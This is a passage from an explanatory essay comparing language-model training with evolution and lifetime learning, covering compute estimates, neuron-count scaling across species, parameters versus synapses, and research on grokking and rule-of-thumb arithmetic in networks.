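Both teams also worked out when these methods follow the gradient. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the update approaches the true gradient if the random change to each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows. Each change has to be tiny because the changes add up across all the parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000. If the changes are too large, the update can point in a completely different direction. Kaya and Hashemi constructed an example in which EGGROLL's mutations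 push the model away from the best solution even when it starts right next to it. The biological derivations also require variation to be small.

Evolution strategies are also useful when developers can score a model's behaviour but cannot calculate the score's gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes one such case, in which the score depends on how a model's answer to a question compares with its separate judgement of its own knowledge.

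These experiments support the comparison in terms of the direction of change. Random mutation and scoring can improve the same networks that gradient descent improves, sometimes by more than standard reinforcement learning does. The experiments give much less evidence that selection could build a capable language model from random weights with a realistic amount of compute, because nearly all the impressive results begin with a model that backpropagation has already trained.

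### Evolution or a lifetime's learning?

Lande's equation does not show which biological process training most resembles, because many processes follow gradients. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) group brains with artificial networks and compare both with evolution, arguing that all three reach a fit with the world through many small, blind adjustments. They estimate that a cubic millimetre of human cortex has 50,000 neurons with about 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or some 300 million synapses in all.

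Even a bacterium can follow a gradient. In the LessWrong discussion *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), one commenter gave the example of *E. coli*, which alternates between swimming straight and tumbling to face a random direction. It swims straight for longer when food is becoming more plentiful, so on average it moves towards the food. Following a gradient is therefore no sign of intelligence, and it matters a great deal what the process adjusts and what it rewards.

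In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares training with evolution and in-context learning with what a person learns in a lifetime. Training is slow, needs huge amounts of data and can destroy old skills, whereas a trained model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Evolution and human learning differ in much the same way. On this view, comparing a model's trillions of training tokens with the words one child hears is a mistake, because the tokens correspond to the experience of all the child's ancestors.

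Steve Byrnes, whose theory of inborn reactions came up earlier, disagrees. In his answer to CuriousApe11, he wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, by searching over things like the brain's layout and what it finds rewarding, and that the learning itself happens during life. Developers choose a network's layout and training method, so on this view they do evolution's job, and gradient descent corresponds to the changes in a child's synapses. Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, also compares training with learning in a lifetime. Byrnes acknowledges that other thinkers, including Steven Pinker, give learning during life a smaller role.

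Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejects comparing the training of a language model to either evolution or a child's learning. A language model learns by imitating text that people have written, whereas evolution does not work by imitation and a child learns largely by acting in the world.

One way to test these views is to compare how much information each process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair has four possible values, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. By Patel's rough estimate, a leading model in 2026 has 5 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, more than 13,000 times as much as the genome.

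The brain's wiring would not fit in the genome either. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing where each of 100 trillion synapses leads would take about 450 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes therefore have to encode rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which.

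On this test, a model's parameters look more like synapses than genes. They can store football results and chemical formulas, which people learn rather than inherit. Buckman accepts that this counts against his comparison. A model at the start of a conversation also knows far more than a newborn.

The test is not conclusive, though. A reader of Buckman's essay replied that the important part of a model may be much smaller than its parameter count suggests, with most of the parameters there to make training easier. The bottleneck is also a problem for the view that evolution left nearly everything to learning. Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour is innate and comes from compact wiring rules. A foal can walk soon after birth, so the genome evidently stores useful skills as well as a way to learn them. A model starts training with random parameters and no such skills.

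Grimmer's comparison of data supports Buckman less than it first seems to, because evolution and training kept very different amounts of what they took in. If one line of parents and children heard 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, it would have heard 730 billion words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Grimmer calls the similarity "a remarkable coincidence". But with a generation every 25 years, the ancestors had only 4,000 generations of selection, and no gene recorded what anyone had said. Gradient descent adjusted GPT-3's parameters to predict every token, which is how a model can remember a sentence.

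Training and natural selection can also be compared by what they reward. Grimmer imagines a bird that has to identify a series of predators before it is old enough to breed, with a small risk of death from each mistake. If the risk is 1 percent, a slow learner that makes 50 mistakes has a 60 percent chance of surviving, and a fast learner that makes 20 has an 82 percent chance. The fast learner is about 35 percent more likely to breed, even if both birds end up equally good at identifying predators. Selection therefore favours learning quickly as well as ending up skilled. Grimmer treats a training run as one lifetime, and evolution as an outer loop that adjusts how each run starts and how it learns.

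An ordinary training run has no such outer loop. Developers judge the finished model, so its mistakes early in training don't count against it. If that were all, it would be simple to explain why, as the third position holds, scale adds skills without adding efficient learning, since nothing in training would reward learning efficiently.

Pre-training does reward one kind of fast learning, however. The loss is an average over every position in a text. Suppose a document lists 20 words in an invented code, each with its translation. A model that learns the code after two examples will predict the other 18 translations well and have a lower loss than a model that needs ten examples. Gradient descent therefore favours fast learning within a document, as selection favours it within a bird's life. This is good evidence for Buckman's comparison, but only for in-context learning. The loss does not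 reward a model for becoming better at storing new knowledge in its parameters, which stay fixed while it reads.

Training therefore has features of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, which fits Amodei's suggestion that pre-training lies between them. Parameters store particular facts, as synapses do, but they also contain a general ability to learn tasks, which people get partly from their genes. Neither comparison covers all of training, so anyone who argues from one of them has to show that the comparison holds for the feature in question.

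The choice also affects the cost objection. If training is like evolution, believers have to explain why it would succeed when selection rarely produced intelligent species. If training is like learning in a lifetime, that rarity matters much less, because nearly every child learns to speak and reason. But believers then lose some of their own evidence. Blind search did produce the human brain, but training would correspond only to the learning a brain does after evolution has designed it, and a poor design might learn badly at any scale.

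### How much compute each comparison implies

In his interview with Limitless, Patel said that evolution took perhaps 10⁴⁰ operations to produce the human brain, and that one human life up to the age of 18 takes about 10²⁴. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Process | Operations | Compared with the 5 × 10²⁶ run |
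|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the human brain | about 10⁴⁰ | 20 trillion times as many |
| One childhood | about 10²⁴ | one five-hundredth as many |

Patel did not explain where his two figures came from, but a simple calculation could produce the smaller one. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses handles ten signals a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eighteen years last about 570 million seconds, which gives 5.7 × 10²³ operations. Both the signal rate and the choice to count each signal as one operation are guesses. Cannell's figure for a thirty-year-old, 10²⁵, is higher than the extra twelve years can explain.

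The figure for evolution, 10⁴⁰ operations, would be enough to run about 600 million human brains continuously for 500 million years, roughly as long as animals have had brains.

If training has to match evolution, intelligence looks very far off. According to Patel, the compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, closing a 20-trillion-fold gap would take 22 years. He expects shortages of energy and advanced chips to end this growth rate by 2030.

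This calculation assumes that gradient descent needs as many operations as selection did, which is unlikely. Selection took whole lifetimes to identify which mutations helped, while backpropagation uses each batch to calculate which way to adjust every parameter. Even for a very small language model, evolution strategies needed about 180 times as much chip time as backpropagation, and Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that this disadvantage can grow with the number of parameters. The gap could therefore be far smaller than 20 trillion, but no experiment has measured how much smaller. Shulman treats evolution generally as something like an upper limit on how hard the search can be, and the 10⁴⁰ figure is better understood that way.

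If training only has to match the computing a brain does in a lifetime, developers passed that point some time ago. The 5 × 10²⁶ run used as much compute as 500 childhoods by Patel's figure, or 50 thirty-year lives by Cannell's. A shortage of compute would then be a poor explanation for why people still learn some things more easily than models do. The difference would more likely come from what people inherit or how brains learn, as supporters of the third position believe. More scale might still make up for a worse design, but a comparison with one human life doesn't show how much more would be needed.

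People who place pre-training somewhere between the two processes can choose any estimate from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁰ operations. That range spans 16 orders of magnitude, so their view is compatible with almost any forecast of when intelligence will arrive.

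## Do neuron counts track intelligence, and do parameters correspond to neurons?

Estimates of how much computation a brain does during childhood start from a count of synapses, and the believers' account of human evolution starts from a count of neurons. Both depend on these counts being a measure of what a brain can do. Applying them to AI models also requires assuming that parameters correspond to something in the brain.

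### How to count the neurons in a brain

The older way to count neurons is stereology, in which researchers cut a brain into thin slices, count the neurons in small sample areas and use those counts to estimate the total. If they sample too few places, the estimate can be badly wrong, because some parts of a brain contain far more neurons per gram than others.

In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method that makes the tissue uniform before anyone samples it. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe how her group used it on a whale:

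1. They cut the brain into regions and the regions into blocks, and weighed each block. Half of the whale's cortex made 148 blocks.
2. They ground each block in detergent. As *All brains are made of this* explains, this breaks the outer membranes of the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, so each nucleus stands for one cell.
3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, measured the volume of the liquid and shook it to spread the nuclei evenly.
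4. They counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and multiplied the average up to the full volume.
5. They added an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons but not to those of other cells, and checked at least 500 nuclei to find what share were neurons.

Suppose the samples average 100 nuclei in 100 nanolitres, or a million per millilitre. Then 50 millilitres of liquid contain nuclei from 50 million cells. If a fifth of the nuclei carry the antibody, the block had 10 million neurons. The method is quick and reliable, but it destroys all evidence of how the neurons were connected.

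### The rodent rule and the primate rule

Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to some power, and the power differs between groups of animals. In a written discussion with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shulman cites Herculano-Houzel's exponents of about 1.6 for rodents and 1.1 for primates. If one rodent has ten times as many neurons as another, its brain should be about 40 (10^1.6) times as heavy. For primates, it should be about 13 (10^1.1) times as heavy.

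The difference arises because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. In the example, brain mass per neuron quadruples in the rodent but rises by only a quarter in the primate. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76 grams, yet the capuchin has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning. A mouse has about 70 million neurons in a brain of 0.4 grams. If the rodent rule held that far, a rodent with 86 billion neurons, the human total, would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

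Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give exponents from a larger set of species, in which the group "other mammals" includes rodents, elephants, carnivores and hoofed animals:

| Animals | Part of the brain | Exponent | Increase in mass for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other mammals | Whole brain | 1.29 | 20 times |
| Primates | Whole brain | 1.13 | 13 times |
| Other mammals | Cortex | 1.58 | 38 times |
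| Primates | Cortex | 1.09 | 12 times |

The primate advantage therefore lies mostly in the cortex. Patel's comparison of primate brains with the transformer depends on it.

Herculano-Houzel's best-known conclusion is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the mass one would expect of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and only that number is remarkable. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, compared with 8 to 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

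The fit is looser for the cortex than for the whole brain. A formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use to predict a primate's cortical neurons from its brain mass gives 24.5 billion for a human, about 50 percent more than the actual number. A brain can also follow the rule for cell numbers while some of its regions grow more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites figures from the early anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. So the finding rules out an unusual number of neurons for our brain size, but our neurons may still be connected in some new way.

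### Elephants and whales

Elephants have more neurons than people but are not more intelligent, so the total number of neurons does not determine intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of ours.

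Humans rank first in neuron count only if we exclude the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has about 45. Herculano-Houzel's group suggests that the elephant's extra neurons serve sensing and movement, perhaps control of the trunk. That is plausible, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* argues that the cerebellum also contributes to thinking. In humans, it holds about four-fifths of all neurons.

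Whales make even cortical neuron counts a doubtful measure of intelligence. Researchers using stereology estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, about 15 billion in the harbour porpoise, and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale, which is more than twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has recognised or the neuron count is a poor guide.

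Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half a minke whale's brain and found the equivalent of 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate. A primate cortex of that mass should have about 36 billion. The group attributes the difference between the two whale estimates to sampling. The earlier team had looked at 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per sample area. The two methods roughly agree on the number of glia, the far more numerous supporting cells. The group counted 133.5 billion cells other than neurons and estimates that a third of them are blood-vessel cells. That leaves 89 billion glia, close to the earlier estimate of 98 billion.

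This is good evidence against 12.8 billion, although it comes from one whale and from the group whose theory was at stake. It doesn't settle the neuron counts of other whales. The group's figure of 3 billion for the pilot whale is a prediction from the scaling rule, not a count. An old direct count in the fin whale found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, nearly three times the density in the minke. At that density, a minke's cortex would have 7 to 8 billion neurons, as many as a great ape's.

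### How researchers score an animal's intelligence

Researchers once relied on the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Humans rank first by this measure, but capuchins rank above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Absolute brain size tracks performance on these tests more closely.

In the largest experimental comparison, from 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In the first, an animal found food in the same place several times, then watched the experimenter move it elsewhere. The animal failed if it kept searching the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, which the experimenter then replaced with a transparent one. The animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the tube's wall. Absolute brain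 volume predicted success across species better than the other measures they tried, such as brain size relative to body size or social group size.

Both tasks measure the ability to hold back an obvious but useless movement, which is a narrow part of intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that even "self-control" is too broad a name for this ability. The term usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither task offers that choice.

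The link with brain size also may not extend beyond monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, finds that on the moved-food task only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and that brain size predicted scores only among them. But the other groups were small, with six species of lemur-like primates and three of birds, so the reanalysis could easily have missed a real ability in them.

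Birds also weaken the link between brain size and self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as apes on the tube task, though a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's more than 400. Great tits, whose brains weigh about a gram, also did well in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*.

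Neuron counts explain part of this. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species and found them very tightly packed in parrots, crows and other songbirds. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion in the part of its forebrain that corresponds to our cortex, slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in a brain over four times as heavy. But a raven has only about 1.2 billion, roughly a fifth of a chimpanzee's number, and it still matches the chimpanzee on the tube task. One reason may be that the task is too easy to show which is cleverer, if ravens and apes both score close to the maximum. Parrots, by contrast, do badly on the tube task even though they can wait a long time for a better reward, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* questions whether the task measures what it should.

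AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) gave 83 people descriptions of how four unnamed animals behave in the wild. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and another bird and primate had twice as many. On the whole, readers judged the pair with more neurons to be more intelligent. In *Neurons And Intelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander was struck that readers rated the bird with more neurons above the primate with fewer, which suggests that the different layout of bird and mammal brains matters little. But the test covered only four species, and its result depends heavily on how impressive readers find tool use.

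The number of neurons in the cortex, or in its bird equivalent, is probably the best predictor of cognitive ability across distantly related species among the measures tried so far. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call it the strongest anatomical correlate to date, or second only to the number of neurons in regions that combine information from several senses. Among primates, brain mass predicts nearly as well because it grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons (an exponent close to 1).

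There is no agreed scale of animal intelligence to compare neuron counts with. Adam Shriver of the research organisation Rethink Priorities says that neuron counts roughly track people's intuitions about which species are clever, and those intuitions partly reflect how much an animal resembles us. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, rejects the idea that any species is uniformly more intelligent than another.

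### Brain size among people

MRI scans let researchers compare brain volume with test scores in living people. Most early studies were small, and positive results were easier to publish, so in 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and applied it to 13,608 British adults. After adjusting for height, social background and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would therefore score about 3 IQ points higher on average, and brain volume accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in scores. Short tests measure ability imprecisely, and Shulman puts the correlation at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for measurement error.

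Growing up in a richer family might produce both a larger brain and a higher score. To reduce this problem, James Lee and colleagues compared siblings in a 2019 sample of 1,022 people. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a corrected correlation of 0.18, so part of the link is probably causal.

A simple calculation shows why nobody should extend this relationship to other species. A chimpanzee's brain is about 69 percent smaller than a human's. If one standard deviation in human brain size is 10 percent, the chimpanzee is about seven standard deviations below the human average. If each of those lowers ability by 0.19 standard deviations, a chimpanzee should have an IQ of about 80, or near 60 if the correlation is 0.4. Unlike chimpanzees, people with those scores can talk, so the small differences in brain size among humans do not capture what separates the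 two species.

Larger human brains may not have more neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group reported in 2015 that mice with larger brains did not have more neurons than others of their species, because cell size varied instead. Guppies did gain neurons, as described earlier, but only when deliberately bred for larger brains. Nobody has checked whether people with higher test scores have more neurons.

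Shulman also cites a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive ability, which would mean genes for size account for about 6 percent of the genetic variation in ability. He suspects much of the rest comes from mildly harmful mutations, along with differences in curiosity, attention and length of childhood. He thinks this fits the experience of AI developers, who find that model size, training data and reward all matter. He adds that the evidence does not show this "cleanly and conclusively".

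### Why more neurons would help anyone think

Scott Alexander asks in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* why more neurons would help someone solve unfamiliar problems. A person with more neurons might remember more facts, but a typical intelligence test allows about a minute to complete a pattern of shapes the person hasn't seen before. If extra neurons only stored more patterns, anyone could catch up with a genius by practising on thousands of puzzles, but practice helps only a little.

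His best answer comes from research on artificial networks. When a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it uses each neuron for several concepts, which researchers call superposition. The concepts then interfere with one another. Having more neurons reduces this interference, so a search through possible solutions may get further before errors overwhelm it.

A friend whom Alexander quotes adds that a large network can represent the same solution in many ways. Learning can therefore start from any of many nearly correct combinations of parameters and improve from there, instead of having to find a single correct one. When a network is barely large enough, getting better at one problem can make it worse at another.

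This account convincingly explains why too few neurons would be a handicap, but it is still a guess about brains, because nobody has compared superposition in people of different abilities. It also implies that extra neurons help less once there are plenty for the concepts in use. If so, it is hard to see why having twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla should give humans language and engineering, unless something else, such as teaching, multiplied the benefit.

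### What Sutskever's slide compares

Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in his 2024 talk. Mammals in general lie near a straight line on the graph, and humans and their extinct relatives lie on a steeper one. According to the partial transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he called this a precedent, an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling".

This relationship differs from Herculano-Houzel's, which compares brain mass with neuron count. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found that, across non-primate mammals, an animal with ten times the body mass has a cortex about 5.7 times as heavy but with only about 2.9 times as many neurons.

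The line for human relatives is steep mostly because their bodies grew so little. By Aiello's figures, brain volume nearly tripled between australopithecines and modern humans. If body mass rose from 40 to 65 kilograms, it grew by only about 60 percent. On logarithmic axes, that gives a slope of about 2, well above the slope of roughly 0.75 for cortex mass against body mass in other mammals. When researchers plot neurons against brain mass instead, humans lie close to the line for other primates.

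Neither graph measures intelligence, and body mass does not improve performance the way compute does in a scaling law for AI. Our ancestors became able to support a larger brain in a body of a given size, and the diet and energy supply discussed earlier may explain that change without any new way of learning. The steeper line is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers will find a second scaling law.

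### Parameters, synapses and neurons

Parameters and synapses both set the strength of connections, so parameters correspond much better to synapses than to neurons. It therefore means little that GPT-3 had twice as many parameters as we have neurons.

In the same talk, Sutskever recalled an argument from his work ten years earlier that does compare artificial neurons with real ones. Real neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only a few steps in a tenth of a second. If artificial neurons are "not too different" from real ones, a ten-layer network can do anything a person can do in that time, because one could copy the person's connections into it. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* criticises him for treating the two kinds of neuron as equivalent.

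A 2021 experiment supports the criticism. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single neuron from a rat's cortex, predicting to the millisecond when it would fire. They needed a network of five to eight layers, and one that worked well had seven layers of 128 units, or about 900 units in all. Much of the complexity came from one kind of receptor. When they removed it from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

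If every step in the brain requires five to eight layers, Sutskever's ten steps become 50 to 80 layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so depth is not the obstacle. Width might be an obstacle, since 900 units for each of 86 billion neurons comes to 77 trillion units. But imitating a neuron's every pulse may take many more units than doing its useful work, as it would take many neurons to imitate one exact multiplication on a chip. And even if a network could hold a copy of someone's connections, gradient descent might not find anything equivalent.

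Parameters also correspond only imperfectly to synapses. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text. A brain can't move a synapse, so the visual system needs separate synapses to detect an edge in each part of the field of view. In this respect, one parameter can do the work of many synapses. Their storage capacities may be more similar. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from the range of synapse sizes in a rat's hippocampus, that a synapse could hold about 4.7 bits. John Morris and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter.

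Many recent models also leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called "experts", and a routing program sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token. The total indicates how much the model can store, while the smaller number indicates how much computing it does per token. Most of a brain's neurons are also silent at any moment, so the total is the fairer figure to compare with a count of all synapses.

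Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so the last two rows of this table are outsiders' estimates. The last column uses a rough figure of 100 trillion synapses in the human brain.

| Model | Total parameters | Source of the figure | Human synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Published | about 570 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | Published | about 150 |
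| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed reports | about 55 |
| Leading models in 2026 | 5 trillion | Patel's rough estimate | about 20 |

Parameter counts are useful for comparing models of the same design trained in the same way, but they can mislead when the training differs. Chinchilla, for example, is smaller than Gopher but performs better. Brain mass has the same weakness, since it is informative among primates but misleading when comparing a capybara with a capuchin. Parameter counts are therefore weak grounds for concluding that models must grow another twentyfold, until they have as many parameters as a brain has synapses, to become intelligent.

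Brains and language models differ far more than that. If each parameter counts as a synapse, then at the human ratio of just over a thousand synapses per neuron, 5 trillion parameters would correspond to about 4 billion neurons, fewer than a rhesus monkey has in its whole brain. Language models can write programs and explain proofs, which monkeys can't do, but they can't find their way through a forest canopy to ripe fruit.

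## Does minimising loss favour general reasoning or cheap shortcuts?

The number of parameters in a network doesn't show what the network uses them for. Training doesn't penalise a network for using energy, but parameters, text and training steps are all limited. The objection about limited resources therefore applies to machine learning too. Training may fill a network with many simple rules because one general mechanism would take too long to learn or use too much capacity. Some of those rules will be shortcuts, which predict well on the training data without capturing what produced it.

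### When a general rule is cheaper

Gwern expected networks to learn to add because memorising sums eventually takes more space than a general method. Suppose each sum takes 7 bits to store and the general method takes 70,000 bits. Memorising takes less space until there are 10,000 sums, after which the general method does.

A network can also learn something in between: rough rules, such as "two numbers near 100 add up to about 200" and "two odd numbers have an even sum". Suppose a few such rules take 5,000 bits of capacity and give the right answer 95 percent of the time. If one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and a wrong answer adds 5 bits to the loss on that token, the rules lower the average loss by 0.00475 bits per token. Replacing them with the general method would lower it by only another 0.00025 bits per token and take 65,000 more bits of capacity. The network could probably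 lower its loss more by using that capacity for names and dates.

Limited capacity favours a general rule most when a model has too many cases to store and no set of rough rules covers nearly all of them.

### How a small network learned to add

Addition on a clock face comes close to meeting both conditions. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 passes the top and lands on 37, and knowing that sum helps little with the next. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on such problems and discovered grokking, the delayed generalisation that the Believer cites. The networks took longer to generalise when the training set was smaller.

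Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, went through this training set 40,000 times and tested the network on the remaining sums. It learned in three phases:

1. **Memorisation (passes 0 to 1,400).** The network learned the training sums by heart and did badly on the others.
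2. **Circuit formation (passes 1,400 to 9,400).** Its test results barely changed, but a general method of addition developed alongside the memorised answers. (A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together do one job.)
3. **Cleanup (passes 9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

The general method treats numbers as rotations. If the 113 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, turning by a and then by b ends at a + b, and going past the top subtracts 113 automatically. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, combines them with the usual trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c the score

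cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle, and the network added up the scores for five values of k. A single value of k would leave some answers hard to tell apart. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99.

Nanda and colleagues removed these five waves from the network's output at different points in training. Removing them did steadily more damage throughout the second phase, so the network was learning gradually for thousands of passes before its test results improved.

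### Why the general method replaced the memorised answers

These networks generalised only with weight decay (a small penalty on large parameter values) or a similar constraint. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore strengthens whichever circuit produces a given level of confidence with the smallest parameters.

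A memorising circuit needs larger parameters for each example it adds, but a general circuit does not. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which the general circuit is more efficient. In this case, a penalty on parameters helps the general circuit, contrary to the objection that such a penalty favours shortcuts.

Varma and colleagues tested the theory by further training a network that had already learned to add, using only some of the same sums. When they used too few, its accuracy on the others fell to nearly zero, even though no new example contradicted what it had learned. The strength of the weight decay did not affect this result, as the theory predicts. They also trained 200 networks with amounts of data somewhat above their estimate of the critical point. At least six of these networks generalised only partly, including one that got 83 percent of unseen sums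 right.

The theory is incomplete, because other researchers have seen networks generalise late without weight decay. It also assumes that a network either memorises or uses the general method. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that language is different, because a language model needs many circuits that vary in efficiency and in how quickly they form during training.

### Larger networks and real text

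Larger networks memorise faster, so adding parameters can delay generalisation. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on clock-face division. The smallest learned nothing useful. Somewhat larger ones generalised straight away, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Only the largest memorised first and generalised later. According to their fitted formula, a network with twice the capacity needed to store the data takes about 3,100 passes to memorise it, while one ten times larger takes about 21.

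More data had the opposite effect. Song and Ye predicted that on clocks with more than about 168 hours, no size of network would memorise first in all ten of its training runs. This was true at 193, 197 and 199 hours, but not at 173, 181 or 191. They also measured the size at which memorising became as quick as generalising. They expected networks to start memorising first at that size, but this estimate was typically about 48 percent too high. The experiments support Gwern's view that parameters and data have to grow together, but only for one kind of arithmetic.

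The storage limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter, mentioned earlier, comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They measured it by training networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, until the networks could store no more. Networks trained on ordinary text memorised details of individual passages until they reached this limit. With more text, they memorised less about individual passages and learned more patterns that applied to many passages.

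Multiplying 3.6 bits by the number of parameters and dividing by the number of training tokens gives a rough idea of how much well-known models could have memorised:

| Model | Storage available per training token |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.1 bits |
| Gopher | 3.4 bits |
| Chinchilla | 0.18 bits |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.002 bits |

GPT-3's loss was about 2.5 bits per token, so in principle it had the capacity to memorise most of what it could not predict. LLaMA-3 8B had the capacity to memorise only about one bit per 500 tokens, so it could achieve a low loss only by finding patterns that many passages share. These capacities are upper limits, because a model that sees most of its text only once will not memorise all it could. The shared patterns need not involve reasoning.

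Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Across ten saved versions of the model, they counted a training passage as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. The model memorised many more passages before it improved on mathematics and coding tests than before it improved on common-sense questions. After its loss on the memorised passages had levelled off, the model kept sending different passages through increasingly similar sequences of experts, which suggests that it was still developing shared methods.

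This is weaker evidence than the experiments on clock arithmetic. Li and colleagues note that a model can have low loss on a passage it has not yet seen, which other researchers would call generalisation. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump at about that time.

### Arithmetic by many rough rules

Large language models do not seem to add in the way Gwern expected. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one part of the network with that part's output on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. They repeated this for each part to find which ones affected the answer.

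In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. This came to 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations, and 91 percent of them followed a recognisable rule of thumb. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to a pattern in just one of the two numbers. For 226 − 68, several such neurons become active. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer.

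The model has not simply memorised the sums, because there are about 500,000 additions of two whole numbers with a result of 1,000 or less, far too many for 3,200 neurons to handle one by one. It relies on rules of thumb rather than a single method of adding, even though its 15 trillion training tokens must have included a great deal of arithmetic. These rules already accounted for most of its accuracy early in training, and the 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results. This counts directly against Gwern's argument, because addition was his own example.

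The experiment covered only numbers that fit into a single token, and the model had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its working can add long numbers one column at a time, which takes only small sums and a rule for carrying. People do much the same with sums they learned by heart. Rough rules can therefore be part of a general method if something else combines them correctly.

### A board, a city and a solar system

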